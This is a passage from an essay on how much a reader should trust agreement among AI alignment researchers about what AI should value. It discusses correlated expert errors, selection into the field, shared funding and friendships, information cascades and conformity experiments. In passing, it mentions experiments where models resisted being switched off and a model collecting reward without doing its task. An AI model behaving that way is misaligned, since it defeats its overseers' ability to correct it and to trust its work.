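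The result also depends on how accurate the researchers are. If each were like Ada, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, a 20% chance of a common source would reduce the value of ten endorsements from 58:1 to about 1.05:1. Ten people who are only slightly better than a coin toss would almost never be unanimous without some outside influence, so the harder a question about values is, the more reason there is to suspect such an influence when everyone gives the same answer.

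The model is harsh in assuming that the source has no connection with the truth. If the essay was 90% likely to reach the right conclusion, fifty endorsements would be worth about 9 to 1, the same as the essay alone. The model also assumes that the source always produces complete agreement, so a single refusal would rule out the source as the explanation.

The model also shows why a correlation is not enough to work out what a group's agreement is worth. The errors of any two researchers in the model have a correlation of about 0.51. With that correlation, the formula for the effective number puts ten endorsements at about 15 to 1 and fifty at about 18 to 1, but the correct figures are 3.8 to 1 and 1.04 to 1. The formula assumes that shared influence pulls everyone a little on every question, whereas in this model it either controls everyone completely or is absent. Pilditch and colleagues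 point out that different kinds of influence can produce the same correlation, so the reader needs to know how the researchers influence one another as well as how much.

### Correlations among human experts

In *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, Kallen and Cooke (2002) measured how correlated real experts are. They used studies by Delft University of Technology in which panels of experts estimated various quantities. Each panel also answered some questions whose answers the researchers already knew. For each of these questions, Kallen and Cooke recorded whether each expert's best estimate was above or below the true value, then calculated how strongly the experts' results were correlated.

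In one panel, eight experts on atmospheric dispersion answered 23 such questions for a European and American nuclear safety study. Correlations between pairs of experts ranged from 0.23 to 0.76 and averaged about 0.55. On 10 of the 23 questions, all eight were wrong in the same direction. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened less than once on average. In another panel, five property investment managers predicted office rents in Dutch cities, and their correlations averaged 0.32. According to the formula, the eight dispersion experts were worth about 1.6 independent experts and the five managers about 2.2.

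Kallen and Cooke also tested whether each panel's results could have come from independent experts. They rejected independence in 12 of 26 panels, and remarked that this was weaker evidence of dependence than many people would have expected. But they also noticed that panels that had answered more questions failed the test more often. Of the 12 panels with at least 15 questions with known answers, 11 failed, compared with 1 of the 14 panels with fewer. Many of the panels that passed may have answered too few questions for the test to detect a correlation.

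These correlations don't capture every shared error. About 65% of the dispersion experts' estimates were too low, and the calculation removes that general tendency before comparing them. If all eight had underestimated every quantity, there would have been no correlation to calculate, even though all their errors were in the same direction. Similarly, this measure could not detect a serious error shared by researchers who undervalue something on every question they consider.

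In *Question the Consensus of Experts*, Gaba cites earlier research that found an average correlation of 0.6 between managers' sales forecasts. Gaba suggests that ten similar experts may provide no more information than two or three independent ones, which would fit a correlation between about 0.26 and 0.44. But the 0.6 is the correlation between forecasts, and the formula uses the correlation between errors. Managers who all correctly expect ice cream to sell better in July will make correlated forecasts without sharing a mistake. Gaba also warns that close agreement can lead a business to underestimate uncertainty when forecasters agree only because they use similar information and methods and talk to one another.

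Experts' opinions can be correlated even when the experts use different information. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu modeled mathematically how the correlation between two judges depends on the number of cues, or pieces of information, how the judges weigh them, how consistent the judges are, and how correlated the cues are with each other. This last factor turned out to be central. Suppose one doctor goes by a patient's temperature and another by the patient's pulse. Because a fever raises both, the doctors will usually agree, and hot weather could mislead both of them. Moral theories and intuitions about cases are also correlated cues, to the extent that philosophers have adjusted the theories to fit the intuitions.

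For both the dispersion experts and the property managers, Kallen and Cooke found that weighting experts by past performance worked better than adjusting for their average correlation. They scored the combined estimates for calibration, which measures how well the stated uncertainty matches the true values. Adjusting for correlation scored 0.0001 for the dispersion experts and 0.02 for the managers. Giving more weight to experts who had done well on the questions with known answers scored 0.36 and 0.33.

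### Values have no answer key

Kallen and Cooke could calculate these figures because they could look up the right answers. The correlation r is between errors, and recording an error requires knowing the right answer. Nobody can look up whether people should stay in charge of their future, so nobody can calculate r for opinions on that question.

Goldman thinks that track records may be a layperson's best evidence about experts. His example is a prediction of an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, which laypeople can't check now but anyone there that day will be able to. An astronomer whose earlier predictions came true has therefore earned some trust. No similar observation will show whether a chicken's suffering matters as much as a person's. *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (Lackey 2018) quotes the philosopher Sarah McGrath, who argues that we have no independent and uncontroversial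 way to check who has moral expertise.

It is easy to measure how often researchers agree, but this doesn't show how often they are right. Suppose two researchers answer a hundred yes-or-no questions about values and agree on 82 of them. They could both be 90% accurate with independent errors, in which case they would both be right on 81 questions and both wrong on 1. Or they could both be no better than a coin toss, with errors that have a correlation of 0.64, and would both be right on 41 questions and both wrong on 41. Someone who sees only their answers can't tell these cases apart, yet an answer they share is almost certainly correct in the first case and has only a 50% chance of being correct in the second.

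The researchers could even be less accurate than a coin toss. Smith (2024), in *Philosophical Agreement and Philosophical Progress*, argues that this is a real possibility for many philosophical questions, because people tend to judge evidence in a way that favours what they already believe. In a 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about two invented studies, one showing that it deters murder and the other that it doesn't. Each side was more convinced by the study that supported its view. If philosophers reason like this, they will probably keep the answer they started with, and whether the majority ends up right will depend largely on how many started with the right one. Smith concludes that agreement among philosophers usually gives no reason to believe what they agree on.

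Smith's argument also affects the calculation for independent opinions. If each researcher would endorse a correct description with probability 0.4 and an incorrect one with probability 0.6, ten endorsements would be evidence against the description, at 58 to 1. Suppose the reader thinks there is a 40% chance that the researchers have these probabilities, and a 60% chance that they have the reverse, like Ada, and so lean towards the truth. Ten endorsements would then favour the description by about 1.5 to 1, no more than one endorsement from Ada did at the start.

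Smith's conclusion is probably too strong when applied to the ten researchers' whole description. She thinks the bias is worst where people have firm convictions before they study a question, as they often do about how to live. Few people outside the field have firm convictions about whether an AI system should let its operators retrain it. On questions like that, researchers are more likely to have followed the arguments, although Smith points out that students can quickly become attached to whatever view is popular where they study.

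### Substitutes for an answer key

As the nearest substitute, the reader could ask the ten researchers factual questions that have known answers and are connected with their views about values. She could ask, for example, how many land animals farms slaughter each year, what proportion of people in a certain country want AI systems to refuse certain requests, or how often a published experiment found that a model resisted being switched off. She could then record the direction of each error and calculate the correlations as Kallen and Cooke did. Their results suggest that she would need more than 15 questions.

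A high correlation between researchers' factual errors would be more informative about whether they share errors about values than a low one. If they make the same mistakes about facts that anyone can check, they probably make at least as many of the same mistakes about values, where nothing forces a correction. But if their factual errors were independent, they could still share a moral outlook they all absorbed as students. For example, researchers who disagree about the number of farmed fish could all overlook the same considerations about whether fish matter.

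Another substitute is the link between people's answers and their backgrounds. Smith repeats an observation by the philosopher G. A. Cohen about the distinction between statements that are true because of what they mean, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and statements that are true because of how the world is. Most of Cohen's contemporaries at Oxford accepted the distinction, and most philosophers of his generation who had studied at Harvard did not. The truth about the distinction is the same in both places, so something else must have contributed to the difference.

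If a survey records where people trained, this kind of difference gives a rough estimate of r. In an invented example, 80% of researchers from one university endorse the description and 40% of those from another do, and the two groups are the same size. Overall, 60% endorse it, so the variance in individual answers is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. Each university is 20 percentage points from the average, so the variance between them is 0.2², or 0.04. The correlation between two people from the same university is 0.04 divided by 0.24, or about 0.17. Ten researchers from the same university would therefore be worth about four independent ones.

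This estimate leaves out every other influence the ten share, so the real correlation could be considerably higher. The estimate could also be too pessimistic, because one university may have taught its students a good argument that the other had missed. The method also requires some variation. If everyone in the survey read the same book at the same age, there is no way to tell from their answers what difference the book made.

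Past moral errors are the remaining substitute, and probably the weakest. The reader could list moral questions on which educated people once agreed and count how often they were wrong. For example, Locke refused to extend toleration to atheists, and many of his contemporaries would have done the same, which is evidence that thoughtful people from one society can share a moral error.

Such cases are hard to turn into a number. People remember the questions on which nearly everyone was wrong, such as slavery, and seldom list the ones on which nearly everyone was right, such as whether murder is acceptable. A list of famous errors will therefore exaggerate how often whole societies go wrong. But it also omits any errors that people still haven't recognised, which biases it in the opposite direction. Nobody knows which bias is larger.

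These substitutes can narrow the range of reasonable values for r but can't determine it exactly. The measured averages of 0.32 and 0.55 are a sensible place to start, but they come from two panels that Kallen and Cooke chose as illustrations, and both panels answered factual questions. A reader who allowed for values between 0.2 and 0.6 would count the ten researchers as between 1.6 and 3.6 independent people. If each researcher were as reliable as Ada, their endorsements would raise the reader's confidence from 50% to between 65% and 81%. This calculation doesn't account for a hidden common source or the possibility that the researchers lean away from the truth.

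At the top of that range, asking ninety more researchers from the same field would raise the effective number only from 1.6 to 1.7. Asking one equally reliable person whose errors were uncorrelated with theirs would instead raise it to 2.6.

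## Checking for shared background

The ten researchers' errors may be correlated because of what they had in common before they thought about target values. Some of this comes from school, university and the wider culture, and some from how people enter the field, which can produce a majority for a view even if nobody in the field discusses it.

### How selection produces a majority

Suppose 30% of a population think AI systems should give a lot of weight to animals' interests, and these people are five times as likely as everyone else to become alignment researchers. If 5% of them and 1% of everyone else join the field, then a group of 1,000 people produces 15 researchers who hold the view and 7 who don't. So 68% of the entrants hold it before doing any research, although nobody has copied anyone, given in to pressure or heard a new argument.

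In general, selection multiplies the odds:

odds inside the field = selection ratio × odds outside it

Here the selection ratio is 5 and the odds outside are 30 to 70, so the odds inside are 15 to 7. Each further round of selection multiplies the odds again. Suppose people join a reading group, win a place on a training programme and then get a job, and each step favours those who hold the view by a factor of five. The odds become 5 × 5 × 5 × 30/70, or about 54 to 1. About 98% of the people hired would then hold a view that most of the population don't.

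The reader could predict these majorities from the 30% and the selection ratios without knowing whether the view was correct. If the ratios would have been the same whether or not it was correct, the majority inside the field gives her no evidence beyond what she could learn from the population.

Selection can also favour people who are right. Physics departments prefer students who are good at mathematics, and such students make fewer mistakes in physics. The reader needs to know what a field selects for. People often enter alignment because they think AI could go badly wrong. That is mostly a factual belief and no sign of good moral judgement, but it may go together with certain values. Someone who cares a great deal about future generations has more reason than most to worry about extinction, and so to join the field.

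### Theism among philosophers of religion

Philosophers of religion are a useful comparison because they have described how their beliefs changed over time. *Religious beliefs and philosophical views* (De Cruz, 2018) compares three earlier surveys, in which 60% to 73% of philosophers of religion were theists, compared with 12% to 24% of other philosophers.

In a 2020 survey, about 67% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards atheism. *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?* argues that if there are experts on whether God exists, they are philosophers of religion, not philosophers in general. Philosophers of religion are more often theists, which could be evidence that God exists, but it may be that theists are more likely to take up the subject. Adriano Mannino, whom Pearce quotes in *Philosophy 101 (philpapers induced) #8*, compares the two explanations and prefers the second.

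In the largest of the three surveys, about 34 of the 47 philosophers of religion were theists, as were about 103 of the other 884 philosophers. Roughly one theist in four therefore worked in philosophy of religion, compared with roughly one in sixty non-theists. If selection were the whole explanation, theists would have to be about 15 times as likely as non-theists to choose the field. That is plausible, since people with little interest in God are unlikely to choose a career writing about him.

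De Cruz asked 139 philosophers of religion how they came to the subject and whether their beliefs had changed. About 44% mentioned their religious upbringing or identity as a reason for specialising in it, and 33% mentioned an interest in the philosophical questions. Only 7% said they wanted to defend or spread their views.

When surveyed, 118 of the respondents were theists, atheists or agnostics. Of the 85 theists, 11 had once been atheists or agnostics, and of the 33 atheists and agnostics, 12 had once been religious believers. So about 86 of the 118 had started out as believers, and 85 were theists when surveyed. The changes almost cancelled out, as one would expect if selection had produced the majority.

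Conversions in these figures are easy to misread. Only 12 of the 86 people who started as believers gave up their belief (14%), while 11 of the 32 who started as non-believers became theists (34%). Because far more people started as believers, former believers still made up a much larger share of the atheists and agnostics than former non-believers did of the theists, as De Cruz notes. The difference in starting numbers also weakens Mannino's inference, drawn from preliminary results, that the net movement away from theism is a sign that expertise doesn't support it.

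This doesn't show that the arguments favour theism either. A person who has recently come to believe in God is more likely to take up the subject than a lifelong atheist, so selection probably increased the number of converts in the sample. Some people may also have changed their minds before studying any philosophy.

The survey relied on self-reports, and De Cruz suspects that philosophers understate how much anything other than argument influences them. Still, someone with no opinion about God should give little weight to the theist majority in the field, because most of its members were already believers before they entered it.

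### Who alignment researchers are

The most detailed survey of alignment researchers' backgrounds is now more than two years old. In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) report responses from about 125 researchers surveyed by AE Studio, a company that does alignment research. Most were under 30. The post describes the sample as 84% male in one place and gives a ratio of about nine men to one woman in another, although 84% would be closer to five to one. About 55% called themselves politically progressive to some extent, and only four called themselves conservative.

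AE Studio also used a questionnaire that measures how much people value tradition, compassion and liberty. Respondents scored low on tradition and high on compassion. Their liberty scores roughly followed a bell curve.

These results fit parts of the ten researchers' description better than others. People who score high on compassion would probably want AI to consider animals whether or not they had heard a good argument for it. The low value on tradition may explain why the description doesn't mention preserving any inherited way of life. But a shared love of liberty is less likely to explain why all ten want people to stay in charge, because liberty scores varied widely. Even this is uncertain, because someone can want a lot of personal freedom without caring whether humanity controls its AI systems.

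AE Studio recruited nearly all its respondents through posts on LessWrong, an online forum popular with people who worry about AI. The sample therefore can't show how many alignment researchers share that background, and it may exaggerate the similarities between them. It also describes the field in early 2024, when about 60% of respondents had been involved in it for less than two years. The newer surveys by Field and CaML don't solve these problems, because their samples of alignment researchers were small or unrepresentative.

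### Common reading, funders and friends

A more recent article in Transformer, *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, describes a field whose members read the same writers, take money from the same donors and often live with or date one another. Many prominent researchers say that Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays and his Harry Potter fan fiction helped persuade them to join. The article is based on interviews, so it can show that such ties exist but not how common they are.

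Many of the field's donors have strong ties to effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Its largest causes have included global health, animal welfare and risks from AI. A researcher who came to alignment through effective altruism may have accepted that animals matter years before thinking about what AI should value. If all ten researchers took this route, their agreement about animals could come from the movement rather than from their research.

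The best-known of these donors is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has given more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI since January 2024. It is also the main funder of Transformer, which discloses this in the article. If anything, that connection might soften the criticism, so it isn't an obvious reason to dismiss the article's reporting on the field's ties.

A donor can create agreement without changing anyone's mind. If a foundation supports groups whose aims it shares, those groups will hire more people while others struggle to pay their staff. Hiring through friends has a similar effect. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, told Transformer that it was much easier to take on someone he already knew than "a random person from the internet", whom he would have to vet. This is a sensible way to save time, but friends of current researchers are more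 likely than strangers to share their outlook.

Many researchers also post their work on the field's own forums, either LessWrong or the more selective Alignment Forum, where new members have to earn the trust of existing ones. Transformer points out that researchers who skip academic journals avoid a slow and often careless review process but lose a check by people outside their circle.

Other fields have close ties too. Academics marry each other so often that they have a name, the "two-body problem", for the difficulty of finding two jobs at one university. The alignment field has also become less dependent on a few private donors. Since 2023, governments including those of Britain, Canada and Australia have set up institutes and funded research, and many small specialist organisations have started up. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, have risen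 about twentyfold in three years.

More organisations don't necessarily mean more varied backgrounds, because new bodies often hire from old ones. Transformer gives the example of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose head of safety used to work at OpenAI and founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center. Even if the ten researchers work for ten different employers, the reader should still ask where each of them worked before.

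### Whether research corrects the views people bring to it

Selection would matter less if research regularly changed people's minds. A field could attract people with one view and still reach the right answer if the evidence were strong enough to overcome that view.

Some experiments suggest that researchers judge evidence partly by whether they like its conclusion. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) describes a classic study in which psychologists reviewed one of two manuscripts about students who had occupied a campus building. The manuscripts were identical except that the activists had better well-being than other students in one and worse in the other. Left-leaning psychologists gave higher ratings to the version in which the activists had better well-being. Norwegian researchers who assessed a fictitious study of relations between majorities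 and minorities showed a similar preference.

Borjas and Breznau examined whether researchers' politics affect their results. They used an earlier experiment in which 158 researchers, working in 71 teams, received the same data and were asked whether immigration reduces public support for welfare programmes. Before starting, the researchers rated how immigration laws in their country should change, on a scale from 0 (tougher) to 6 (more relaxed). Nearly half chose 5 or 6, fewer than 8% chose 1 or 2, and nobody chose 0.

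Each team first reproduced a published study that had found no effect. It then extended the analysis as it thought best, for example choosing which countries to include and whether to count all immigrants or only recent arrivals. The teams produced 1,253 estimates of how support for welfare programmes changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. In a tenth of the estimates, support fell by at least 7 percentage points, and in another tenth it rose by at least 5.

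Borjas and Breznau sorted the teams into 31 that favoured immigration, 9 that opposed it and 31 that were moderate. On average, the teams in favour found that support rose by 1.4 points, while the moderate teams found a fall of 0.8 points and the opposed teams a fall of 1.9 points. These differences are small, but after Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the researchers' experience, team size and academic discipline, the gap between the teams in favour and those opposed grew to 8.5 points. About two-thirds of that gap came from combinations of five choices in the analysis.

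This contradicted the original report on the experiment, also co-written by Breznau, which had concluded that researchers' characteristics did not explain the differences. Borjas and Breznau say that the earlier analysis adjusted for the teams' choices of method, and so removed the effect that politics would have through those choices. It was like testing whether bad-tempered drivers have more accidents by comparing only drivers who go at the same speed.

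Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) soon challenged the new result in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, arguing that it depends on a coding error that effectively left out 80 estimates from four teams, all of which went against the hypothesis. The statistical model compared teams with others in the same disciplinary category, so a team alone in its category had nothing to be compared with. When Auspurg and Brüderl corrected the error, the effect was no longer statistically significant. According to the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, they tried 84 versions of the analysis and found a significant effect only in the original and two close variants.

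Borjas and Breznau replied in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026) that there was no coding error and that their conclusions needed no correction. They had run 883 versions of their own for the original paper and found an effect in 88% of them, using a fairly lenient significance threshold. The two sides disagree about which versions are reasonable.

Whoever is right about the coding, a result that can depend on four of 71 teams is weak evidence. Borjas and Breznau call their analysis exploratory and acknowledge that nine teams are too few to measure the effect of opposing immigration. Their result doesn't establish that alignment researchers' politics determine what they find.

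Two other, undisputed features of the experiment matter more here. Competent teams with the same data reached opposite answers, so the data left a lot of room for judgement. The researchers who volunteered also leaned heavily to one side. If the disputed estimates were right, that lean would affect what the field appeared to find. The average across all 71 teams would be about half a point above the moderate teams' average. If 31 teams had opposed immigration and 9 had favoured it, the overall average would have been about 2 points below that of the moderate teams.

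Arguments about values probably leave at least as much room for people's backgrounds to influence their conclusions as data on immigration do. De Cruz cites studies in which theist philosophers were more impressed by arguments for God's existence and atheists by arguments against it. But background doesn't completely determine where people end up. Only 18% of the philosophers in her own survey said that their religious beliefs had changed little or not at all. One began to lose his faith as a student while reading David Hume. Another started as an atheist, worked through many arguments on both sides and came to believe in God. Many others kept their basic position but became less dogmatic or found better reasons for it.

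### Whether a belief's origin undermines it

Around 1100, the philosopher al-Ghazālī wrote that inherited beliefs had lost their hold on him as a boy, when he saw that "Christian youths always grew up to be Christians", and that Jewish and Muslim youths likewise kept the religion they were raised in. Philosophers still disagree about whether he was right to react this way.

Roger White, whose argument De Cruz summarises, compares such influences to a pill that gives people a belief at random. Nobody chooses their parents, so the religion parents pass on is as accidental as the pill's effect. White also thinks a given body of evidence supports only one rational attitude to a claim. If so, two people who draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence because they grew up in different homes can't both be rational.

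Others reply that two scientists can often read the same evidence and reasonably disagree about what it shows. Katia Vavova holds that people must revise a belief only if its origin gives them a good independent reason to think they are mistaken. De Cruz gives the example of a voter who comes to believe that immigrants are swamping her country, then learns that a political campaign had identified her as anxious and sent her fake news. She should doubt her belief because she has a reason to think the campaign misled her. People who learn only that they would have believed something else if they had grown up elsewhere don't yet have such a reason.

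Miriam Schoenfield suggests that people can rationally keep beliefs they formed early in life, since these are less likely to conflict with the rest of what they believe. De Cruz objects that this would allow a person raised as a young-earth creationist to rationally remain one, as long as she refused to take in any science.

De Cruz applies Vavova's principle to her own field. If a Christian philosopher realises that his upbringing led him to the subject, that alone gives him no reason to think his views unreliable. She is more worried that most philosophers of religion treat Christianity, a general belief in God and scientific naturalism as the only serious possibilities, and ignore others such as polytheism and Taoism. Draper and Nichols, who work in the field themselves, also call it too narrow, as well as too partisan, in *Diagnosing bias in philosophy of religion* (2013).

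Alignment researchers could have the same problem. If few of them are conservative or value tradition highly, they may never have seriously discussed a future in which AI mostly helps communities go on living as their grandparents did. All ten would then have chosen the same option from a short list, and their agreement would be poor evidence against options not on it.

White and Vavova disagree about whether people may keep a belief they already have, but the reader is deciding whether to adopt one. Even if Vavova is right and each of the ten can reasonably go on believing the description, the reader still needs some reason to think they would have been less likely to agree if the description were wrong. The Oxford philosophers in Cohen's example might be entitled to keep the view common there, but an outsider who knew that Harvard's philosophers would probably reject it would learn very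 little from the agreement at Oxford.

### Training that tracks the truth

Physicists also share a training, and nobody thinks this discredits their agreement about gravity. One difference is that physics students can check what they are taught, for example by timing a pendulum to work out how strong gravity is. If the textbook figure were wrong by half, thousands of students would notice every year.

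Physics also leads people with different starting points to the same answers. A Christian, a Muslim and a Hindu who study it in different countries will agree on how long a stone takes to fall from a tower, whereas the youths al-Ghazālī observed kept the beliefs they had started with. And physics training helps people overturn what it taught them. Physicists who had learned that time passes at the same rate for everyone came to accept Einstein's theory that it doesn't, because the theory fitted their observations better.

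Other kinds of training mainly pass on a view. A political party's summer school will produce loyal supporters whether or not the party's policies are any good. Its graduates may be able to recite many arguments and answer the usual objections, but they could have done the same for the opposite policies if the party had adopted those.

Alignment training can include both conclusions that students can test by experiment and conclusions that they can assess only by argument. A student who trains a small model and watches it collect its reward without doing the task has seen for herself why people may need to correct an AI system. If she discusses an essay on the moral importance of animals with classmates who all admire it, she can examine the argument, but she can't run an experiment to check its conclusion.

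She may still learn something from the discussion if the course includes the best replies to the essay and some students finish unconvinced. If all the students in a seminar reach the same answer to a question that divides moral philosophers, either they have found an unusually good argument or the seminar resembles the summer school. The reader can ask for the reading list to see whether it includes those replies.

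### Tests for shared background

The most direct test is to find out what people thought when they entered the field. A training programme could ask applicants about target values and ask them again several years later. Without such records, the reader can ask the ten researchers what they used to think, although people tend to remember their old opinions as closer to their present ones than they were. If eight of the ten held the view before they had read anything about alignment, their research can't have led them to it.

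Records of this kind need to include people who left. Suppose 100 people enter the field, of whom 68 endorse the description and 32 don't. Later, 8 of the 68 and 24 of the 32 leave. That leaves 60 who endorse it and 8 who don't, so support has risen from 68% to 88% without anyone changing their mind. A survey of current members would miss this. Interviews with the 24 could show whether they left because they disagreed about the target or for an unrelated reason, such as pay. People who have left may also speak more freely than those who still work in the field.

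People who changed their minds after joining provide better evidence than people who arrived convinced, but the count has to include changes in both directions. De Cruz's figures show that the changes should be measured as a share of those who started on each side. If 30% of the people who entered as opponents of the description came to accept it, and only 5% of its supporters came to reject it, something in the field is moving people towards it. That could be a good argument or the wish to fit in. The reader can ask the converts which argument persuaded them and whether they accepted the description before or after they began working with people who believed it.

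The reader can also break the answers down by how respondents entered the field. In an invented survey of 100 researchers, 80 came through effective altruism or online forums, and 90% of them endorse the description. The other 20 came from university computer science or government, and 45% of them endorse it. Overall support is 81%, mostly because the first group is so much larger. Weighting the two groups equally would lower it to about 68%. If support were 81% in both groups, effective altruism and the forums would be unlikely to explain the agreement, though a similar education or culture still might.

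AE Studio published its anonymised survey data, so anyone can already try a small version of these tests. If people who had just joined the field valued compassion as highly as those who had been in it for years, they probably brought that value with them. If the veterans valued it much more, either the field had changed them or less compassionate people had left. The data can't show which, because each person took the survey only once.

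People who enter the field through the new government institutes could be a better comparison, if they haven't already spent years in the older network. A civil servant who used to inspect nuclear power stations has probably not read the same fan fiction as the ten researchers. If she and others like her endorsed the same description after a few years of working on AI, shared reading and friendships would be a less convincing explanation of the agreement.

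## Checking for social pressure and copying

Researchers from different backgrounds can still end up saying the same thing once they work together. Some of this is persuasion, but people also adjust to their colleagues' opinions without learning any reasons for them.

### Four ways to fall in line

Suppose nine of the ten researchers have endorsed the description, and the tenth, Maya, thinks people should eventually hand power to a wise AI system. Her colleagues' agreement could affect her in at least four ways.

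- Rational copying: Maya decides that nine colleagues probably know something she doesn't, and adopts their view. She means what she says, but her main reason is that they agree, and she would reconsider if she learned that they had copied one another.
- Conformity of belief: Disagreeing makes her uncomfortable, and she gradually comes to see things as the others do. She can give reasons, but she found them after her view had changed. If she moved to a group with a different view, her opinion would probably change again.
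- Public agreement with private doubt: Maya endorses the description but still thinks it is wrong. Her anonymous answer would differ from her signed one.
- Silence for fear of cost: She says nothing because she might lose her job or her funding. The sign is a gap in the record, such as people who decline to answer or who criticise the field only after leaving it.

*A normative theory of luck* distinguishes following others because they may be better informed from following them because opposing a crowd feels uncomfortable. An anonymous survey could reveal private doubt, and perhaps the views of people who had kept silent. It would not reveal copying or conformity of belief, because researchers who had come to hold a view in these ways would give the same answer in public.

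### Information cascades

Copying can lead a whole group to the wrong answer even if nobody makes a mistake in reasoning. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows how this happens in an information cascade, where people follow earlier opinions and stop adding information of their own.

Suppose the researchers decide one after another whether to endorse the description. Each has a private judgement that is right 70% of the time, and these judgements are independent given whether the description is correct. Each researcher sees what the earlier ones decided but not why. If the evidence for and against endorsing is evenly balanced, she follows her own judgement.

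Ada goes first and follows her own judgement. If Ben's judgement differs from hers, the two cancel out and he follows his own, so his decision, like Ada's, shows what he privately thinks. If both endorse the description, Maya, who goes third, knows of two judgements in favour. She endorses it too, whatever she privately thinks, because a judgement against it would be outnumbered. Her decision therefore gives the fourth researcher no new information, so he is in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him. If Ada and Ben had disagreed, their decisions would have cancelled out and Maya would have followed her own judgement, as Ada did.

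A cascade therefore begins as soon as one side leads by two. Two people in a row are both right with probability 0.7², or 0.49, and both wrong with probability 0.3², or 0.09. Otherwise they disagree and the next pair starts again. The probability that the cascade is wrong is:

0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 0.16

The chance that the group is wrong stays at 16% whether ten people join or ten thousand. If a hundred people had instead pooled their private judgements and gone with the majority, that chance would have been less than 1 in 10,000.

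The result depends on what people do when they are undecided. In the 1992 paper they toss a coin, so Ben's endorsement no longer shows for certain what he thought. Under that rule, the paper's formula puts the chance of a wrong cascade at about 25%.

If the reader knows that the researchers followed their own judgement when torn, ten endorsements out of ten have a likelihood ratio of 0.49 / 0.09, or about 5.4 to 1. Ada's and Ben's opinions alone would give the same ratio, which would raise the reader's probability from 50% to 84%. If the ten endorsements were conditionally independent, the ratio would be about 4,800 to 1.

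*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) mentions patients who turned down good kidneys because earlier patients in the queue had refused them. A patient who hears of five refusals may reasonably suspect that something is wrong with the kidney, even if the later four were relying on the first patient's refusal.

A cascade rests on so little information that a small amount of new information can end it. Suppose a researcher who everyone knows is right 90% of the time publicly rejects the description. Her opinion counts 9 to 1 against it, which outweighs the 5.4 to 1 in its favour, so the people after her will start using their own judgement again. Agreement that depends on punishment or a wish to fit in is harder to shift and, according to the 1992 paper, becomes more robust the longer it lasts. If one good objection changes many people's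 minds, they had probably been copying. If nobody changes their mind, they may have strong reasons for their view or may be under pressure, so the reader needs to look at how they answered the objection.

Cascades are less likely when people share their reasons as well as their conclusions. In a version of the model where everyone can see all earlier private judgements, evidence keeps accumulating and the group eventually gets the right answer. Alignment researchers publish many of their arguments, which helps. But someone who signs an open letter about what AI should value usually adds only a name, and later signatories can see how many people have already signed.

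### What happens when people see each other's answers

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues tested the effect of seeing other people's answers. They divided 144 students in Zurich into 12 groups of 12. Each student sat in a separate cubicle and answered six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006 (the answer was 198).

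The students answered each question five times. Between attempts, they saw the group's average answer for two of the questions, everyone's answers for another two, and no one else's answers for the remaining two. They earned money for estimates within 40% of the truth, and more for closer ones, but nothing for agreeing with one another.

Lorenz and colleagues found that when students in groups of twelve saw other people's answers, their estimates became much less spread out, but the error of the group's combined estimate hardly changed. The estimates also shifted so that the truth lay closer to the edge of their range. The researchers scored this from 6, if half the estimates were below the truth and half above, to 0, if all twelve were on the same side. Seeing others' answers lowered the score by about one point and made the students more confident.

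Farrell soon challenged this interpretation because individual students' estimates had improved. Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues (2011), in *Reply to Farrell*, answered that this was to be expected. If errors are squared, the average individual error equals the group's error plus the spread of the estimates, so the average individual error falls whenever the spread falls and the group's error stays the same.

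For example, suppose the right answer is 100 and two people guess 80 and 140. After seeing each other's guesses, they change their own to 105 and 115.

| | First guesses | Revised guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Average guess | 110 | 110 |
| Average individual error (squared) | 1,000 | 125 |
| Group's error (squared) | 100 | 100 |
| Spread (variance) | 900 | 25 |

Both people are now closer to the truth, so they were right to listen to each other. But an outsider who sees only the revised guesses will probably conclude that the answer lies between 105 and 115, which is false. The reader is in the same position. If the ten researchers have discussed the description for years, their agreement is weak evidence that their views are accurate.

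Later studies found that influence can improve a group's estimate as well as its members' estimates. Becker and Brackbill reported that it reliably did so in decentralised networks, where nobody has much more influence than anyone else. The same experiment found that centralised networks made group estimates worse, according to Northwestern University's *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?*

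Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that neither centralised nor decentralised networks were always better. Centralised influence tended to help when a few people's first guesses were far too high, because those people were unlikely to be the influential ones. Decentralised influence worked better when the first guesses were spread more evenly.

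All these experiments used questions with numerical answers that the experimenters could check. Lorenz and colleagues presumed that people would follow one another even more on matters of opinion, but did not test this. The reader therefore can't conclude that discussion has made the researchers' view worse, only that their agreement after discussion is a poor guide to how many would have reached the view alone.

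### Acting against one's own beliefs

In an experiment from around 1950, Solomon Asch had people state a judgement after others in the room had given an obviously wrong one. The people being tested went along with the wrong answer about 30% of the time. Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, describe a later version in which people conformed less when they thought the task was important and could earn money for correct answers. On hard tasks, the same conditions made people conform more, presumably because they were unsure and relied on others. Questions about target values are both important and hard, so these results don't show how strongly researchers would conform.

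Doctors have sometimes conformed against their own knowledge. In the early 18th century, Lady Mary Wortley Montagu tried to bring variolation from Turkey to England. Variolation protected people from smallpox by putting pus from an infection into a small scratch. Her physician, Charles Maitland, had overseen the procedure on her son and knew it worked, but he was reluctant to perform it in front of other British doctors.

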